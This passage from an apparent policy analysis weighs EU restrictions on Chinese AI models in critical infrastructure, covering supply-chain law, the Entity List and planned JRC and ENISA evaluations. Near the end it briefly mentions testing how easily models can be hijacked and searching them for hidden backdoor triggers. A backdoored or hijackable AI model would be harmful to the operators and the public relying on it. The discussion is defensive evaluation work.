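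It is unclear how such a restriction would apply to a free download. A network operator buys antennas from Huawei and needs its updates, whereas a hospital that runs GLM may have no contract with Z.ai. If the restriction were based on the supplier, the hospital could get GLM from Mistral. Basing it on the model's developer would cover Mistral's copy too, but lawmakers would then have to decide how much retraining makes a model European. That would be difficult for a model like Harvey's, which is built on Kimi K3.

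Even without new restrictions, the EU's NIS2 directive requires operators in critical sectors to manage the security risks in their supply chains. A power company that uses a Chinese model should therefore be able to explain why it chose that model and what the model can access.

Z.ai is on the US Entity List, but that doesn't make it illegal to download GLM, because the list restricts what others may supply to the company and doesn't restrict who may use its models.

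### What could the tests settle?

The EU's tests could answer some of the practical questions. The JRC is comparing Chinese, American and European models, so it could test Küsters's claim that European models are good enough for most industrial work. It could also check whether a cheap Chinese model works as well in Maltese or Estonian as in English. ENISA could test Friar's warning by comparing how easily attackers can hijack each model and how secure its code is.

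Suppose the JRC found that Large 4 could do 95 percent of the tasks that V4.1-Flash could, at four times the cost. Politicians would then know roughly how much more a European model would cost, but they would still have to decide whether it was worth the extra money.

Tests also cannot predict whether Washington will order another cut-off or Beijing will stop the releases. Whether Europe should rely on companies that must follow Chinese censorship rules is also a political question, however well their models perform.

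ENISA could search the models for hidden triggers and report how thoroughly it had looked, but some risk would remain. Governments would have to decide how much risk to accept, and they could reasonably accept more in a search engine than in a power grid.
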